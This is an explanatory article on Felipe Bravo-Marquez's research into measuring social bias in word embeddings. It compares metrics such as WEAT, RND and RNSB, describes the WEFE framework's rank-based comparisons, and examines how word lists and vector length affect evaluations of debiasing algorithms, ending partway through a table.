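# Felipe Bravo-Marquez on measuring bias in language technology: disagreeing metrics and the case for a shared framework

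## Why bias scores for word embeddings are hard to compare

A word embedding represents a word as a fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Algorithms learn these vectors from large collections of text by tracking which words occur near which others, and the vectors absorb social stereotypes along with meaning. Since 2016 researchers have proposed many metrics to measure this stereotyping. Felipe Bravo-Marquez, a computer scientist at the University of Chile, has argued with several co-authors that the resulting scores can't be compared directly. In *WEFE*, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) point out that the existing metrics share one aim but differ in their inputs and outputs. Some take pairs of words, while others take one or more sets of words. Some return any real number, some only positive numbers, and some a value between 0 and 1. WEFE, short for Word Embeddings Fairness Evaluation,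 is their framework for running different metrics in a standard way.

Bravo-Marquez works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Chile's national research agency, ANID, reports in its profile *Felipe José Bravo Márquez* that he earned a doctorate from the University of Waikato in New Zealand in 2017 and has worked since 2019 at the University of Chile, where he is now an associate professor. He supervised the master's studies of two of his co-authors, María José Zambrano and Pablo Badilla. He supervised Badilla jointly with Jorge Pérez, the third author of the 2020 paper.

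### Vectors, targets and attributes

A vector can be pictured as an arrow from the origin of a space, usually one with a few hundred dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "dog" and "cat", end up with arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two word vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

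To test for bias, a researcher needs words for people and words for stereotypes about them. In WEFE, a target set is a list of words for a social group, such as "she, woman, girl". An attribute set is a list of words for a trait, attitude or occupation that anyone could have, such as "poetry, dance, literature". A bias metric (the 2020 paper says "fairness metric") takes target sets, attribute sets and an embedding model, and returns one number for the strength of association between the target and attribute sets.

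### Four ways to compute a score

The best-known metric came out of psychology. The Implicit Association Test times how quickly people pair concepts; most people are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, replaced reaction time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For a single word w, it starts from the difference between the word's average similarity to one attribute set and its average similarity to the other:

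d(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A₁ − mean of cos(w, a) over a in A₂

It then adds up these differences over each target set and subtracts:

WEAT = Σ d(w) over w in T₁ − Σ d(w) over w in T₂

A positive WEAT score means that the first target set is more associated with the first attribute set and the second target set with the second. A negative score means the reverse, and the ideal is 0. Because WEAT is a sum, longer target lists produce larger scores at the same strength of association. A permutation test splits the pooled target words into two equal halves in every possible way, and the p-value is the share of these splits that score higher than the real one.

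The same paper defines a normalised version, the WEAT effect size:

WEAT-ES = (mean of d(w) over T₁ − mean of d(w) over T₂) / standard deviation of d(w) over T₁ and T₂ together

This version runs from −2 to 2, again with 0 as the ideal. For flowers and insects, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues got 1.50 from a widely used embedding model called GloVe, compared with 1.35 in the original experiment on 32 people. They warned against comparing the two figures, because the "subjects" of their test are words rather than people. They also conceded that distances between word vectors have no intuitive meaning, but said their claim depended only on relative nearness, checked across many categories. That is a fair answer if the goal is to show that human stereotypes turn up in embeddings at all, but it is less helpful for measuring how much bias each of two embeddings contains.

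Relative Norm Distance (RND) was built for history. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, wanted to follow stereotypes across the twentieth century, using a separate embedding for each decade of American text. Their metric averages the vectors in each target set and then compares straight-line distances from the two averages to every word in a single attribute set:

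RND = Σ over a in A of ( ‖avg(T₁) − a‖ − ‖avg(T₂) − a‖ )

The ideal score is 0 here too, but the sign is the opposite of WEAT's, so a negative score means that the attribute words lie closer to the first group. The total also grows with the number of attribute words. Scores for single occupations are small. In the decade-by-decade embeddings, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation with about 12% women, whereas a WEAT score of 0.05 would normally be considered negligible bias.

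Garg and colleagues chose the measure for its simplicity and wrote that "many such metrics are reasonable". They also tried cosine similarity in place of distance, and the two measures correlated above 0.95 in most cases. So the choice between angle and distance may not matter much by itself, at least when every vector has length one, as in their study.

Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, had a more practical worry. Geometric metrics, in their view, say little about how an embedding might lead to discrimination in an application, and the existing ones could handle only two groups at a time. Their alternative, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), trains a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to tell negative words from positive ones by their vectors. It then applies the classifier to words such as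 "American", "Mexican" and "Canadian", which ought to carry no sentiment. Each word receives a probability of being negative, and dividing by the total turns these probabilities into shares P(w) that sum to 1. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between these shares and a perfectly even split over the N words:

RNSB = Σ P(w) · ln( N · P(w) )

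The lowest possible score is 0, the ideal, which means an even split. The maximum is ln N, which increases with the number of words in the test (N). On national origin, Sweeney and Najafian measured 0.6225 for GloVe and, for two other popular embedding models, 0.1945 (word2vec) and 0.0102 (ConceptNet). They described their metric as "not directly comparable to WEAT scores".

The WEFE version of RNSB accepts any two attribute sets in place of positive and negative words, and any number of target sets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that this version pools all the target words, so a word's group doesn't affect the score. A high score therefore indicates that an embedding is heavily biased, but not whether the bias follows the stereotype or runs against it. To fix this, the paper first averages the probabilities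 within each group.

### The same four words on every metric

A two-dimensional example makes the mismatch easy to check by hand. All vectors have length one, with "he" at 0 degrees, "physics" at 30, "poetry" at 60 and "she" at 90. The target sets are "she" and "he", in that order, and the attribute sets are "poetry" and "physics".

The word "she" is 30 degrees from "poetry" (cosine 0.87) and 60 degrees from "physics" (cosine 0.50), so the difference between its cosines is about 0.37. By symmetry, the difference for "he" is −0.37. WEAT subtracts the second difference from the first, which gives about 0.73.

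The effect size for the same words is 2, the highest possible value. It would still be 2 if "physics" moved to 44 degrees and "poetry" to 46, although WEAT would then fall to about 0.05. With one word on each side, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap it divides. The problem is less severe in real tests, which use longer lists, but the effect size still measures how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are.

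For "poetry", RND subtracts the distance from "he" (1.00) from the distance from "she" (0.52), which gives about −0.48. Both WEAT and RND indicate that "she" is closer to "poetry", but the WEAT score is positive (0.73) and the RND score is negative. The larger magnitude of the WEAT score does not mean that WEAT has detected more bias. For "physics" alone, RND is +0.48. If a researcher put both words into one attribute set, the two values would cancel and RND would be 0, although WEAT is 0.73 for the same four words.

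RNSB has no single value here. A classifier trained to separate "poetry" from "physics" will assign "she" and "he" unequal shares, but the size of the gap depends on a training setting that penalises large weights. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.02, and shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.19. Swapping the shares between the two words does not change the score.

| Metric | Input | Possible scores | Ideal | Score in the example |
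|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | two target sets, two attribute sets | positive or negative; limits widen with the number of target words | 0 | 0.73 |
| WEAT effect size | two target sets, two attribute sets | −2 to 2 | 0 | 2 |
| RND | two target sets, one attribute set | positive or negative; limits widen with the number of attribute words | 0 | −0.48 for "poetry" |
| RNSB | two or more target sets, two attribute sets | 0 to ln N for N target words | 0 | between 0 and 0.69, depending on training |

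The same problem occurs with real embeddings. In the 2020 paper, Badilla and colleagues ran a set of gender tests on the word2vec model trained on Google News. Its combined scores were 0.90 on WEAT, 0.82 on the effect size, 0.08 on RND and 0.14 on RNSB. Someone who saw only the WEAT score could get the opposite impression of the model from someone who saw only the RND score. All four metrics have an ideal of 0, so each can at least rank several models from less to more biased, and WEFE's comparisons rely on those rankings.

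The question still matters because researchers continue to use these metrics together. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026), for instance, applies both RND and RNSB to the embeddings of emoji with lighter and darker skin tones.

### Separate software and home-made tests

Some of the fragmentation comes from software. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2025) add in *WEFE*, a later paper on the software library, that each metric has its own code and interface, which makes it hard to replicate a study or rerun it with another metric. They found three other libraries that covered bias in word embeddings and offered several metrics. One had five metrics, another three and the third six. *Word Embedding Bias*, a guide from Responsibly, one of these libraries, lists three methods, including WEAT but not RND or RNSB, and refers readers to WEFE for more.

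Papers also use different terms for the word lists. Garg and colleagues use "group" and "neutral" words for what WEFE calls targets and attributes. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues illustrate WEAT with occupations as the targets and gendered words as the attributes, the reverse of WEFE's usage. In a mailing-list post announcing *WEFE*, Bravo-Marquez said the library was for packaging existing metrics, designing new ones, and putting their test words into standard objects called queries. The library's current documentation, WEFE's *Measurement Framework*, lists six metrics, including WEAT, RND and RNSB.

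A further difficulty is that researchers often propose a metric in the same paper as a mitigation algorithm, which alters an embedding to reduce its measured bias, so the algorithm's first test is one that its inventors chose. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced Hard Debias, which removes a learned gender direction from words meant to be neutral. Part of the paper's evidence is a list of analogies that the embedding generated before and after treatment, with the number of raters who found each one biased. Ten raters found "midwife : doctor" biased before treatment. The most criticised pair on the list after treatment was "hostess : bartender", which eight raters found biased.

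Badilla and colleagues warn that an improvement of that kind may not show up on another metric. They also cite Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who argued in 2019 that Hard Debias hides the bias without fully eliminating it. On the gender tests in the 2020 paper, however, the treated version of word2vec did better than the original on all four metrics. Nobody would have known this without a common procedure. The 2025 paper makes the broader point that each mitigation algorithm needs different inputs and the field has no standard way to establish whether one has worked.

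In *Word Embedding Fairness Evaluation*, an article for working data scientists on the website KDnuggets, Badilla and Bravo-Marquez (2020) argue that a "lack of consistency" between metrics makes results hard to compare and validate. They then show how little code a test takes in WEFE. Their example uses eight male and eight female first names as targets, and words for career and family as attributes. The WEAT score is 1.25 for word2vec, 1.32 for a GloVe model trained on Wikipedia and news text, and 0.54 for one trained on Twitter.

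The comparison of three models on one metric and one set of words is sound. The KDnuggets article also reads a score above one as a "moderately strong" association, which is harder to defend because the score grows with the number of names. With eight names a side, 1.25 means an average gap of about 0.16 between the male and female names, and sixteen names a side with the same associations would have scored 2.5. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported 1.81 for the same word lists on another GloVe model, but that figure is an effect size, which is on a different scale. The article also gives WEAT's ideal score as plus or minus 0.5, while the 2020 paper gives 0, which follows from the formula.

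## How WEFE compares metrics and where they disagree

Bias metrics score on different scales, so WEFE compares only the order in which each metric ranks the same embedding models. If WEAT and RND both rank one model as less biased than another, they agree on that pair even if their scores differ in size. According to WEFE's *About* page, the team designed the framework to run a single case study and later published the code as a library. That case study, in the 2020 paper, tested how far four metrics agree.

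### From a query to a ranking

A query combines target sets and attribute sets. Badilla and colleagues give this example:

Q = ({T_women, T_men}, {A_science, A_art})

Every metric has a template (t, a), which states how many target sets and attribute sets it accepts. The template is (2, 2) for WEAT and its effect size, (2, 1) for RND and (N, 2) for RNSB, where N is at least 2. The example query fits WEAT as it stands. For RND, WEFE splits it into two subqueries:

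Q₁ = ({T_women, T_men}, {A_science})

Q₂ = ({T_women, T_men}, {A_art})

Larger queries produce more subqueries, because WEFE takes every combination that fits the metric's template. A query with three religions and two attribute sets would give three subqueries for WEAT and six for RND.

WEFE then runs the metric on every model and every subquery, producing a matrix of scores with one row per model and one column per subquery. Ranking the models also requires a rule for which of two scores indicates less bias, written x ≤F y for a metric F. For all four metrics, the score closer to zero indicates less bias, whatever its sign.

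Next, an aggregation function reduces each row to one number. The function has to satisfy a monotonicity condition:

if x ≤F y and x′ ≤F y′, then agg(x, x′) ≤F agg(y, y′)

If one model is no more biased than another on any query, it must not rank as more biased overall. A plain average of WEAT scores can break this rule. A model with scores of 0.4 and −0.4 would average 0 and rank as less biased than a model with scores of 0.3 and 0.3, although it is more biased on both queries. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4 and 0.3, which ranks them correctly.

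The way scores are averaged can change how models rank. WEFE's user guide *Bias Measurement* runs three gender queries on three GloVe models with 25, 50 and 100 dimensions. The 50-dimensional model has WEAT scores of 0.364, −0.085 and −0.308. It ranks as the least biased of the three models by the plain average, which is about −0.01, but as the most biased by the average of the absolute values, which is 0.25.

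Finally, WEFE sorts the models by their aggregated scores and gives rank 1 to the least biased. Repeating this for each metric produces a matrix with one column of ranks per metric. Every column contains the same whole numbers, so researchers can compare any two with Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. They can also add a column for something other than bias, such as accuracy.

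### What the ranks leave out

Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between models. In the tutorial by Badilla and Bravo-Marquez, three models have average WEAT scores of 0.806, 0.802 and 0.439, which become ranks 3, 2 and 1. The first two scores are nearly equal, but those models are one rank apart, the same as the second and third.

WEFE also discards the direction of bias, at an earlier step, when it takes absolute values. The 50-dimensional GloVe model's two negative scores mean that male words were closer to the arts than female words were, the reverse of the usual stereotype, but they still count towards its bias. A heavily biased model can also rank first if the others are worse.

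Ranking also does not remove every problem of scale, because WEFE averages raw scores before it ranks them. In the user guide, average WEAT scores run from 0.21 to 0.29 for gender and from 1.78 to 2.65 for ethnicity, so an average across both would mostly reflect ethnicity. The guide recommends separate rankings for this reason, but the overall ranking in the 2020 paper is based on a weighted average of raw scores.

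### The 2020 case study

Badilla and colleagues compared seven public embedding models: ConceptNet, fastText, lexvec, two GloVe models (one trained on Twitter and one on Wikipedia and news), word2vec, and a version of word2vec treated with Hard Debias. They used 25 queries of the (2, 2) form: seven on gender, nine on ethnicity and nine on religion. The word lists came from earlier studies.

The correlations below are calculated from the ranks in the paper's table. For WEAT and RND on gender, the ranks are:

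| Model | WEAT rank | RND rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| fastText | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GloVe (Twitter) | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| GloVe (Wikipedia) | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| lexvec | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| word2vec with Hard Debias | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| word2vec | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 22. With n = 7 models, Spearman's formula gives:

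ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 22) / (7 × 48) = 0.61

The same calculation for all six pairs of metrics gives:

| Pair of metrics | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT and effect size | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| WEAT and RND | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| WEAT and RNSB | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Effect size and RND | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Effect size and RNSB | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
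| RND and RNSB | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Badilla and colleagues conclude that the metrics are consistent on gender but much less so on ethnicity and religion. The averages support this, and every pair of metrics agrees less on religion than on gender. Someone who wants an embedding with low religious bias may therefore choose a different one depending on the metric. For instance, RND ranks the Hard Debias version of word2vec as the least biased of the seven embeddings on religion, while WEAT ranks it as the second most biased.

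### How firm is the pattern?

The paper describes the gender correlations between all metrics as high, which overstates them, since WEAT and RNSB correlate at only 0.43. The correlation of 0.79 between WEAT and its effect size is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because both are computed from the same differences in cosine similarity.

Seven models is also a small sample. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would have a correlation of 0.79 or stronger, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. Only two of the six metric pairs for gender reach that level. The correlation of 0.43 between WEAT and RNSB has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 0.9.

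The correlation between metrics can vary widely when fewer models are compared. In one example in the user guide, WEAT and RNSB rank three GloVe models in opposite orders on gender bias, a correlation of −1. Scores elsewhere in the guide, for what appear to be the same queries and models, give a correlation of 0.5. RNSB trains a classifier, so its scores may have changed between runs.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, found the same problem in tests of large language models. Their main comparison used eight tests to rank nine models. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for complete), was 0.07, no better than chance. They acknowledge that W needed to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the study could rule out strong agreement but not weak.

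Before comparing the tests with one another, Guey and colleagues also split each test's items in half and checked whether the two halves ranked the models similarly, a step the 2020 case study lacks. For most tests, the two rankings agreed poorly. A similar check on WEFE's nine religion queries would show whether WEAT ranks the embedding models similarly on both halves. If it doesn't, its disagreement with RND on religion could be noise.

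### Why gender might look better

Badilla and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that gender has received the most attention and that researchers designed most metrics for it. This may be true of the field, but it doesn't fit the metrics in the case study well. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced WEAT using flowers and insects, RND was built to track both gender and ethnic stereotypes, and Sweeney and Najafian first applied RNSB to national origin.

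The choice of models may also be a reason. One of the seven had been treated specifically to reduce gender bias, so the metrics could easily agree on it. Without that model, the mean correlations are 0.60 for gender, 0.46 for ethnicity and 0.39 for religion. Gender still has the highest correlation, but its lead over religion shrinks from 0.41 to 0.21.

RND ranks the seven models in exactly the same order for gender and ethnicity, and for religion only the two GloVe models swap places. The WEAT rankings for gender and ethnicity, by contrast, are almost uncorrelated (0.07). It would be surprising if the models' gender and ethnic biases matched exactly, so RND probably reflects some general property of each embedding. Vector length is an obvious candidate because it affects RND but not cosine similarity.

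WEAT and RND differ on which biases Hard Debias changes most in word2vec. Badilla and colleagues note that the treated and untreated versions differ much less noticeably for ethnicity and religion than for gender. This holds on WEAT, where treatment lowers the gender score from 0.90 to 0.16 but barely changes the scores for ethnicity (0.53 and 0.52) and religion (1.04 and 1.05). On RND, however, the two versions differ more for ethnicity (by 0.12) and religion (0.17) than for gender (0.08).

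### Agreement and accuracy

The 2020 paper treats agreement between rankings as a sign that they are reliable, and the user guide similarly argues that the ordering of the models "makes sense" if the metrics agree. But metrics can also agree because they all fail to measure the same kind of bias. On gender, WEAT, the effect size and RND all rank the Hard Debias version first. All three compare the test words directly with gendered words, which is the association that Hard Debias is designed to remove. Gonen and Goldberg objected that the treated words still cluster with others that had the same bias before treatment, and none of the three metrics measures this clustering.

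In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) compared three metrics, using 23 pairs of gendered words and embeddings trained on three bodies of text. One metric counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male and how many lean female. The other two are based on direct similarity. Scores mostly stayed stable when the researchers retrained the embeddings with different random seeds, but the three metrics generally disagreed with one another.

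This finding does not contradict the 2020 result on gender, because the two studies addressed different questions. Du and colleagues compared scores for individual words and used a demanding measure of consistency, the intraclass correlation. By ordinary correlation, the metrics' scores for words matched well, at 0.84 to 0.92. Even so, Du and colleagues suspect that the metrics capture quite different aspects of gender bias, and they treat consistency as only one part of measurement quality.

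### Bias and quality

In the case study, Badilla and colleagues also examined whether less biased embeddings are better or worse at representing meaning. They compared the bias rankings with a ranking from the Word Embedding Benchmark (WEB), a collection of tests that includes word similarity and analogies, and found no clear correlation. The correlations calculated from the table between WEB and the four overall bias rankings are 0.32 for WEAT, 0.46 for the effect size, and 0.43 for both RND and RNSB.

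These figures are some evidence that better models are less biased, but seven models are too few to be sure. The paper also describes a value of 0.43 inconsistently, as no clear correlation here and as a high one between WEAT and RNSB on gender. In discussing the overall rankings, it puts ConceptNet and fastText in the first two places on every metric, but the table shows this only for RNSB. On the other three metrics, the top two are ConceptNet and the Hard Debias version of word2vec.

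That version dropped from third to fifth place on WEB. Badilla and colleagues suggest that the treatment may have damaged the embedding's performance on similarity and analogy tests. This is plausible, but a drop of two places gives little indication of how large the damage was.

### The library and its limits

WEFE's *Differences between IJCAI version and Current version* lists three metrics added since 2020 (MAC, RIPA and ECT) and five mitigation algorithms: Hard Debias, Multiclass Hard Debias, Double Hard Debias, Repulsion Attraction Neutralization and Half Sibling Regression. Outside users contributed the new metrics. Badilla and colleagues counted more than 42,000 downloads by the time of the 2025 paper.

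All five algorithms run in two steps. The first, "fit", learns a change to the embedding from lists of words, such as pairs of male and female terms. The second, "transform", applies that change to the words the user selects. A researcher can therefore switch algorithms, keep the same words, and measure the result with any of the library's metrics.

The 2025 paper compares WEFE with three other libraries:

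| Library | Metrics | Mitigation algorithms | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEFE | 7 | 5 | July 2025 |
| Fair Embedding Engine | 5 | 3 | October 2020 |
| Responsibly | 3 | 1 | April 2021 |
| EmbeddingBiasScores | 6 | 0 | April 2023 |

The update dates come from WEFE's *Benchmark*, a longer version of the comparison. WEFE's developers did the counting, and the count slightly favours WEFE. Its seven metrics include the WEAT effect size as a separate item, although Responsibly and EmbeddingBiasScores also compute it. WEFE has a clearer lead in mitigation algorithms, documentation and maintenance.

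The benchmark also shows why shared software matters. On a small GloVe model, the WEAT score for female and male terms with family and career words was 0.317. WEFE's version of Repulsion Attraction Neutralization lowered it by 18%, to 0.260, while Fair Embedding Engine's version lowered it by 45%, to 0.175. The two libraries may have used different words to debias the model, since Fair Embedding Engine has its word lists built in. The benchmark's stated conclusion is nevertheless that the libraries reduce bias by similar amounts.

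*Fair Embedding Engine* (Kumar, Bhotia and Kumar, 2020) criticised WEFE soon after its release for having no mitigation algorithms and for accepting only metrics that fitted its abstract scheme. The WEFE team has since answered the first objection in full, and its library now includes all three of the algorithms that Fair Embedding Engine offered. Fair Embedding Engine itself covers only gender bias in English.

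The second complaint is still valid, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. WEFE can run only metrics that take sets of words and a model as input. It can't easily accommodate a metric that also needs, for example, a precomputed gender direction or a comparison of the embedding before and after treatment. WEFE lists four metrics that fall outside its scope for such reasons: Indirect Bias, GIPE, Proximity Bias and Percent Male Neighbours.

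WEFE includes Hard Debias but omits Percent Male Neighbours, a test from the work of Gonen and Goldberg, the best-known critics of Hard Debias. This is a real drawback, because they used the test against that method.

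## How word lists and vector length change the results

Every score and ranking so far depends on word lists that someone chose by hand. Badilla and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that building target and attribute sets is subjective, and that their choice of words might well have affected the rankings. They called for a standard set of queries that all researchers could share.

Changing a single pair of words can reverse a result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, used WEAT to test whether "door" or "curtain" is the more male word. WEAT rated "door" as more male when "masculine" and "feminine" stood for gender, and "curtain" when "man" and "woman" did. Tests with so few words are an extreme case, but *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) reports that the lists in general use are also often too short, contain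 questionable words and seldom cover anything other than gender.

Word lists matter even more in comparisons of mitigation algorithms, because each algorithm also needs its own lists. In *Comparison and Improvement of Bias Mitigation Algorithms for Word Embeddings*, a talk at the University of Chile, Zambrano (2022) said that nobody had compared the algorithms systematically, so it was unclear which one reduced bias the most. In *Unpacking Bias*, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024) then compared how well four algorithms reduced gender bias in one GloVe model, using six metrics. They identified three confounders: the algorithms use different word lists, their training words overlap with the test words, and some of them change the length of the vectors.

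### The algorithms and two more metrics

Hard Debias is the oldest of the four algorithms. Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, describe it step by step. It takes pairs such as "man" and "woman", subtracts one vector from the other, and finds the direction v that best captures these differences. It then removes that direction from every word w that ought to be neutral, and rescales the result to length one:

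w′ = (w − (w · v) v) / ‖w − (w · v) v‖

Finally, it moves the two words in each pair so that both are equally far from every neutral word.

Double Hard Debias first removes a direction related to how often words occur, then applies Hard Debias. Half Sibling Regression predicts the vectors of neutral words from those of gendered words and subtracts the predictable part. Repulsion Attraction Neutralization also tries to change a word's neighbours by pushing the word away from others with a similar bias while keeping it close to its original position.

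The six metrics are WEAT, its effect size, RND, RNSB, RIPA and ECT. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed RIPA (Relational Inner Product Association) as a replacement for WEAT. It is the dot product of a word's vector and a gender direction, so its ideal value is 0. ECT (Embedding Coherence Test), from Dev and Phillips, ranks the attribute words by their similarity to the average male vector and again by similarity to the average female vector. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, so its ideal value is 1.

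### Different word lists

The original versions of the algorithms treat very different numbers of words. Hard Debias neutralises nearly 400,000 words in this GloVe model, the whole vocabulary except for a list of gender-specific words. Double Hard Debias neutralises only 2,000, the 1,000 most similar to "she" and the 1,000 most similar to "he". Half Sibling Regression learns from 223 male and 223 female words and changes everything else. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez had no access to the original list for Repulsion Attraction Neutralization, so they used the Hard Debias lists for it.

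With these default lists, Hard Debias lowered the WEAT score by 0.756, from 0.845, while Double Hard Debias lowered it by only 0.058. When both algorithms used the same lists, the reductions were 0.673 and 0.648. Double Hard Debias had looked weak mainly because it did not change most of the test words. This is the paper's most convincing result, and it is large enough not to need a significance test.

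### Testing on the training words

Once the lists were the same, another problem appeared. The algorithms learned the gender direction from 44 words, which included all 40 target words that the metrics used to test for bias.

Measuring bias with the same words used to remove it is like testing a machine learning model on its own training data, according to Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez. The last step of Hard Debias places "man" and "woman" at equal distances from every neutral word, so a test that compares "man" and "woman" with those words will find no bias, even if other gendered words still have strong associations. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that removing a direction can make words neutral with respect to the pairs that define it, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other pairs, so a word may be neutral between "man" and "woman" but not between "policeman" and "policewoman".

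The overlap is complete partly because Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez built the list of 44 by merging the ten pairs from Hard Debias with the gender words of Garg and colleagues, which were also the test's target words. The original ten pairs contain only 16 of the 40 target words, which is still a lot of overlap but less than the paper's figures suggest.

A smaller conflict involved five attribute words: "maid", "heroine", "mistress", "womanizer" and "hellion". They were on the gender-specific list, so the algorithms left them alone, but the metrics still counted their associations as bias.

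Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez collected 24 pairs of gendered words from the two earlier lists and from dictionaries, then ranked them by hand according to how well each pair represented the two groups. To separate training from testing, they used the 12 odd-numbered pairs for the algorithms and the 12 even-numbered pairs for the metrics. They also required mitigation to include every attribute word and no target words.

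This is a clear improvement, although the ranking of the pairs is as subjective as the lists it replaces. Oddly, the rule for attribute words also means that the algorithms now neutralise "heroine", which is female by definition. It would have been simpler to drop the word from the test. But those five words can't have made much difference among 6,894 attribute words.

### What happens when vectors get shorter

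Hard Debias and Repulsion Attraction Neutralization both start by normalising the model, which means rescaling every vector to length one. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise against doing this before debiasing because a vector's length can carry important information, and Dev and Phillips don't recommend it either. Normalising also changes some bias scores by itself.

The reason is easiest to see if every vector doubles in length. Cosine similarity stays the same, because the factor of 4 in the numerator cancels with the one in the denominator:

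cos(2u, 2v) = 4(u · v) / (2‖u‖ × 2‖v‖) = cos(u, v)

Distance doubles:

‖2u − 2v‖ = 2‖u − v‖

In the earlier example with "she", "he", "poetry" and "physics", doubling the length of every vector would not change the angles between them. WEAT would therefore stay at 0.73, but RND for "poetry" would change from −0.48 to −0.96.

Normalising the GloVe model has the opposite effect, because its vectors get shorter:

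| Metric | Original model | Normalised model |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| WEAT effect size | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| RND | 0.183 | 0.025 |
| RNSB | 0.086 | 0.018 |
| RIPA | 0.227 | 0.034 |
| ECT | 0.823 | 0.819 |

RND and RIPA fall by about 85% although nobody has removed any bias. RNSB falls too, probably because its classifier penalizes large weights and would need larger ones to separate shorter vectors. ECT changes slightly because long vectors no longer dominate the group averages.

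Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez therefore restored every vector to its original length after mitigation. With no other change, Hard Debias lowered RND by 0.153 instead of 0.177, so shorter vectors don't explain most of that improvement. For Repulsion Attraction Neutralization, the reduction in RND shrank from 0.176 to 0.096. Restoring the lengths had a much larger effect on RNSB, where the improvement from Hard Debias dropped from 0.094 to 0.014.

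The RNSB figures need some caution, though. RNSB can't be negative, so it can't fall by 0.094 from a starting score of 0.086. The starting score may have varied between runs.

### Results under equal conditions

The full comparison uses three controls together, which are shared word lists, separate training and test words, and restored vector lengths. Each cell below gives the change in a metric under the original settings, followed by the change with all three controls. A negative change is an improvement on every metric except ECT, where a positive change is an improvement.

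| Metric | Hard Debias | Double Hard Debias | Half Sibling Regression | Repulsion Attraction Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | −0.756 → −0.376 | −0.058 → −0.317 | −0.647 → −0.236 | −0.677 → −0.324 |
| WEAT effect size | −0.519 → −0.429 | −0.030 → −0.283 | −0.145 → −0.166 | −0.428 → −0.328 |
| RND | −0.177 → −0.031 | −0.010 → −0.113 | −0.007 → 0.027 | −0.176 → −0.038 |
| RNSB | −0.094 → −0.008 | −0.027 → −0.010 | 0.007 → −0.001 | −0.092 → 0.006 |
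| RIPA | −0.221 → −0.057 | −0.014 → −0.002 | −0.197 → −0.094 | −0.213 → −0.064 |
| ECT | 0.144 → 0.061 | 0.009 → 0.027 | −0.255 → −0.152 | 0.132 → 0.077 |

(The paper prints the original ECT change for Half Sibling Regression as −0.55, but its standard deviation and a later table both fit −0.255.)

Under the original settings, Hard Debias came first on all six metrics. With the controls, the best algorithm depended on the metric. Hard Debias led only on WEAT and the effect size, Double Hard Debias on RND and RNSB, Half Sibling Regression on RIPA, and Repulsion Attraction Neutralization on ECT.

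Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez focus more on the differences between the algorithms. For each metric, they calculated the standard deviation of the four changes, then averaged it over the six metrics. The average fell from 0.162 to 0.053. They conclude that the algorithms perform more alike when the conditions are the same.

### Smaller gaps or smaller numbers?

The statistical support for that conclusion is weak. The paper calls the fall in spread significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but states its significance threshold as 0.005 in three places. If the intended threshold was 0.05, the result only just passes.

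The paper also calculates the spread in two ways. For most metrics under the original settings, it divides the sum of squares by three (the number of algorithms minus one), which gives a larger figure than dividing by four, as it does with the controls. If we divide by four throughout, the average spread falls from 0.142 under the original settings to 0.054 with the controls, and the p-value is about 0.05.

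Another difficulty is that most of the changes in bias also became smaller. If every algorithm has less effect, the gaps between them will shrink even if one is still several times as effective as another. WEAT is a sum over target words, and the new test has 12 for each gender instead of 20, so its scores should fall by about 40% at the same strength of association. The average reduction in WEAT did shrink by 41%.

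Dividing the spread by the size of the average change corrects for this:

| Metric | Spread, original settings | Spread, with controls | Relative spread, original settings | Relative spread, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0.278 | 0.050 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
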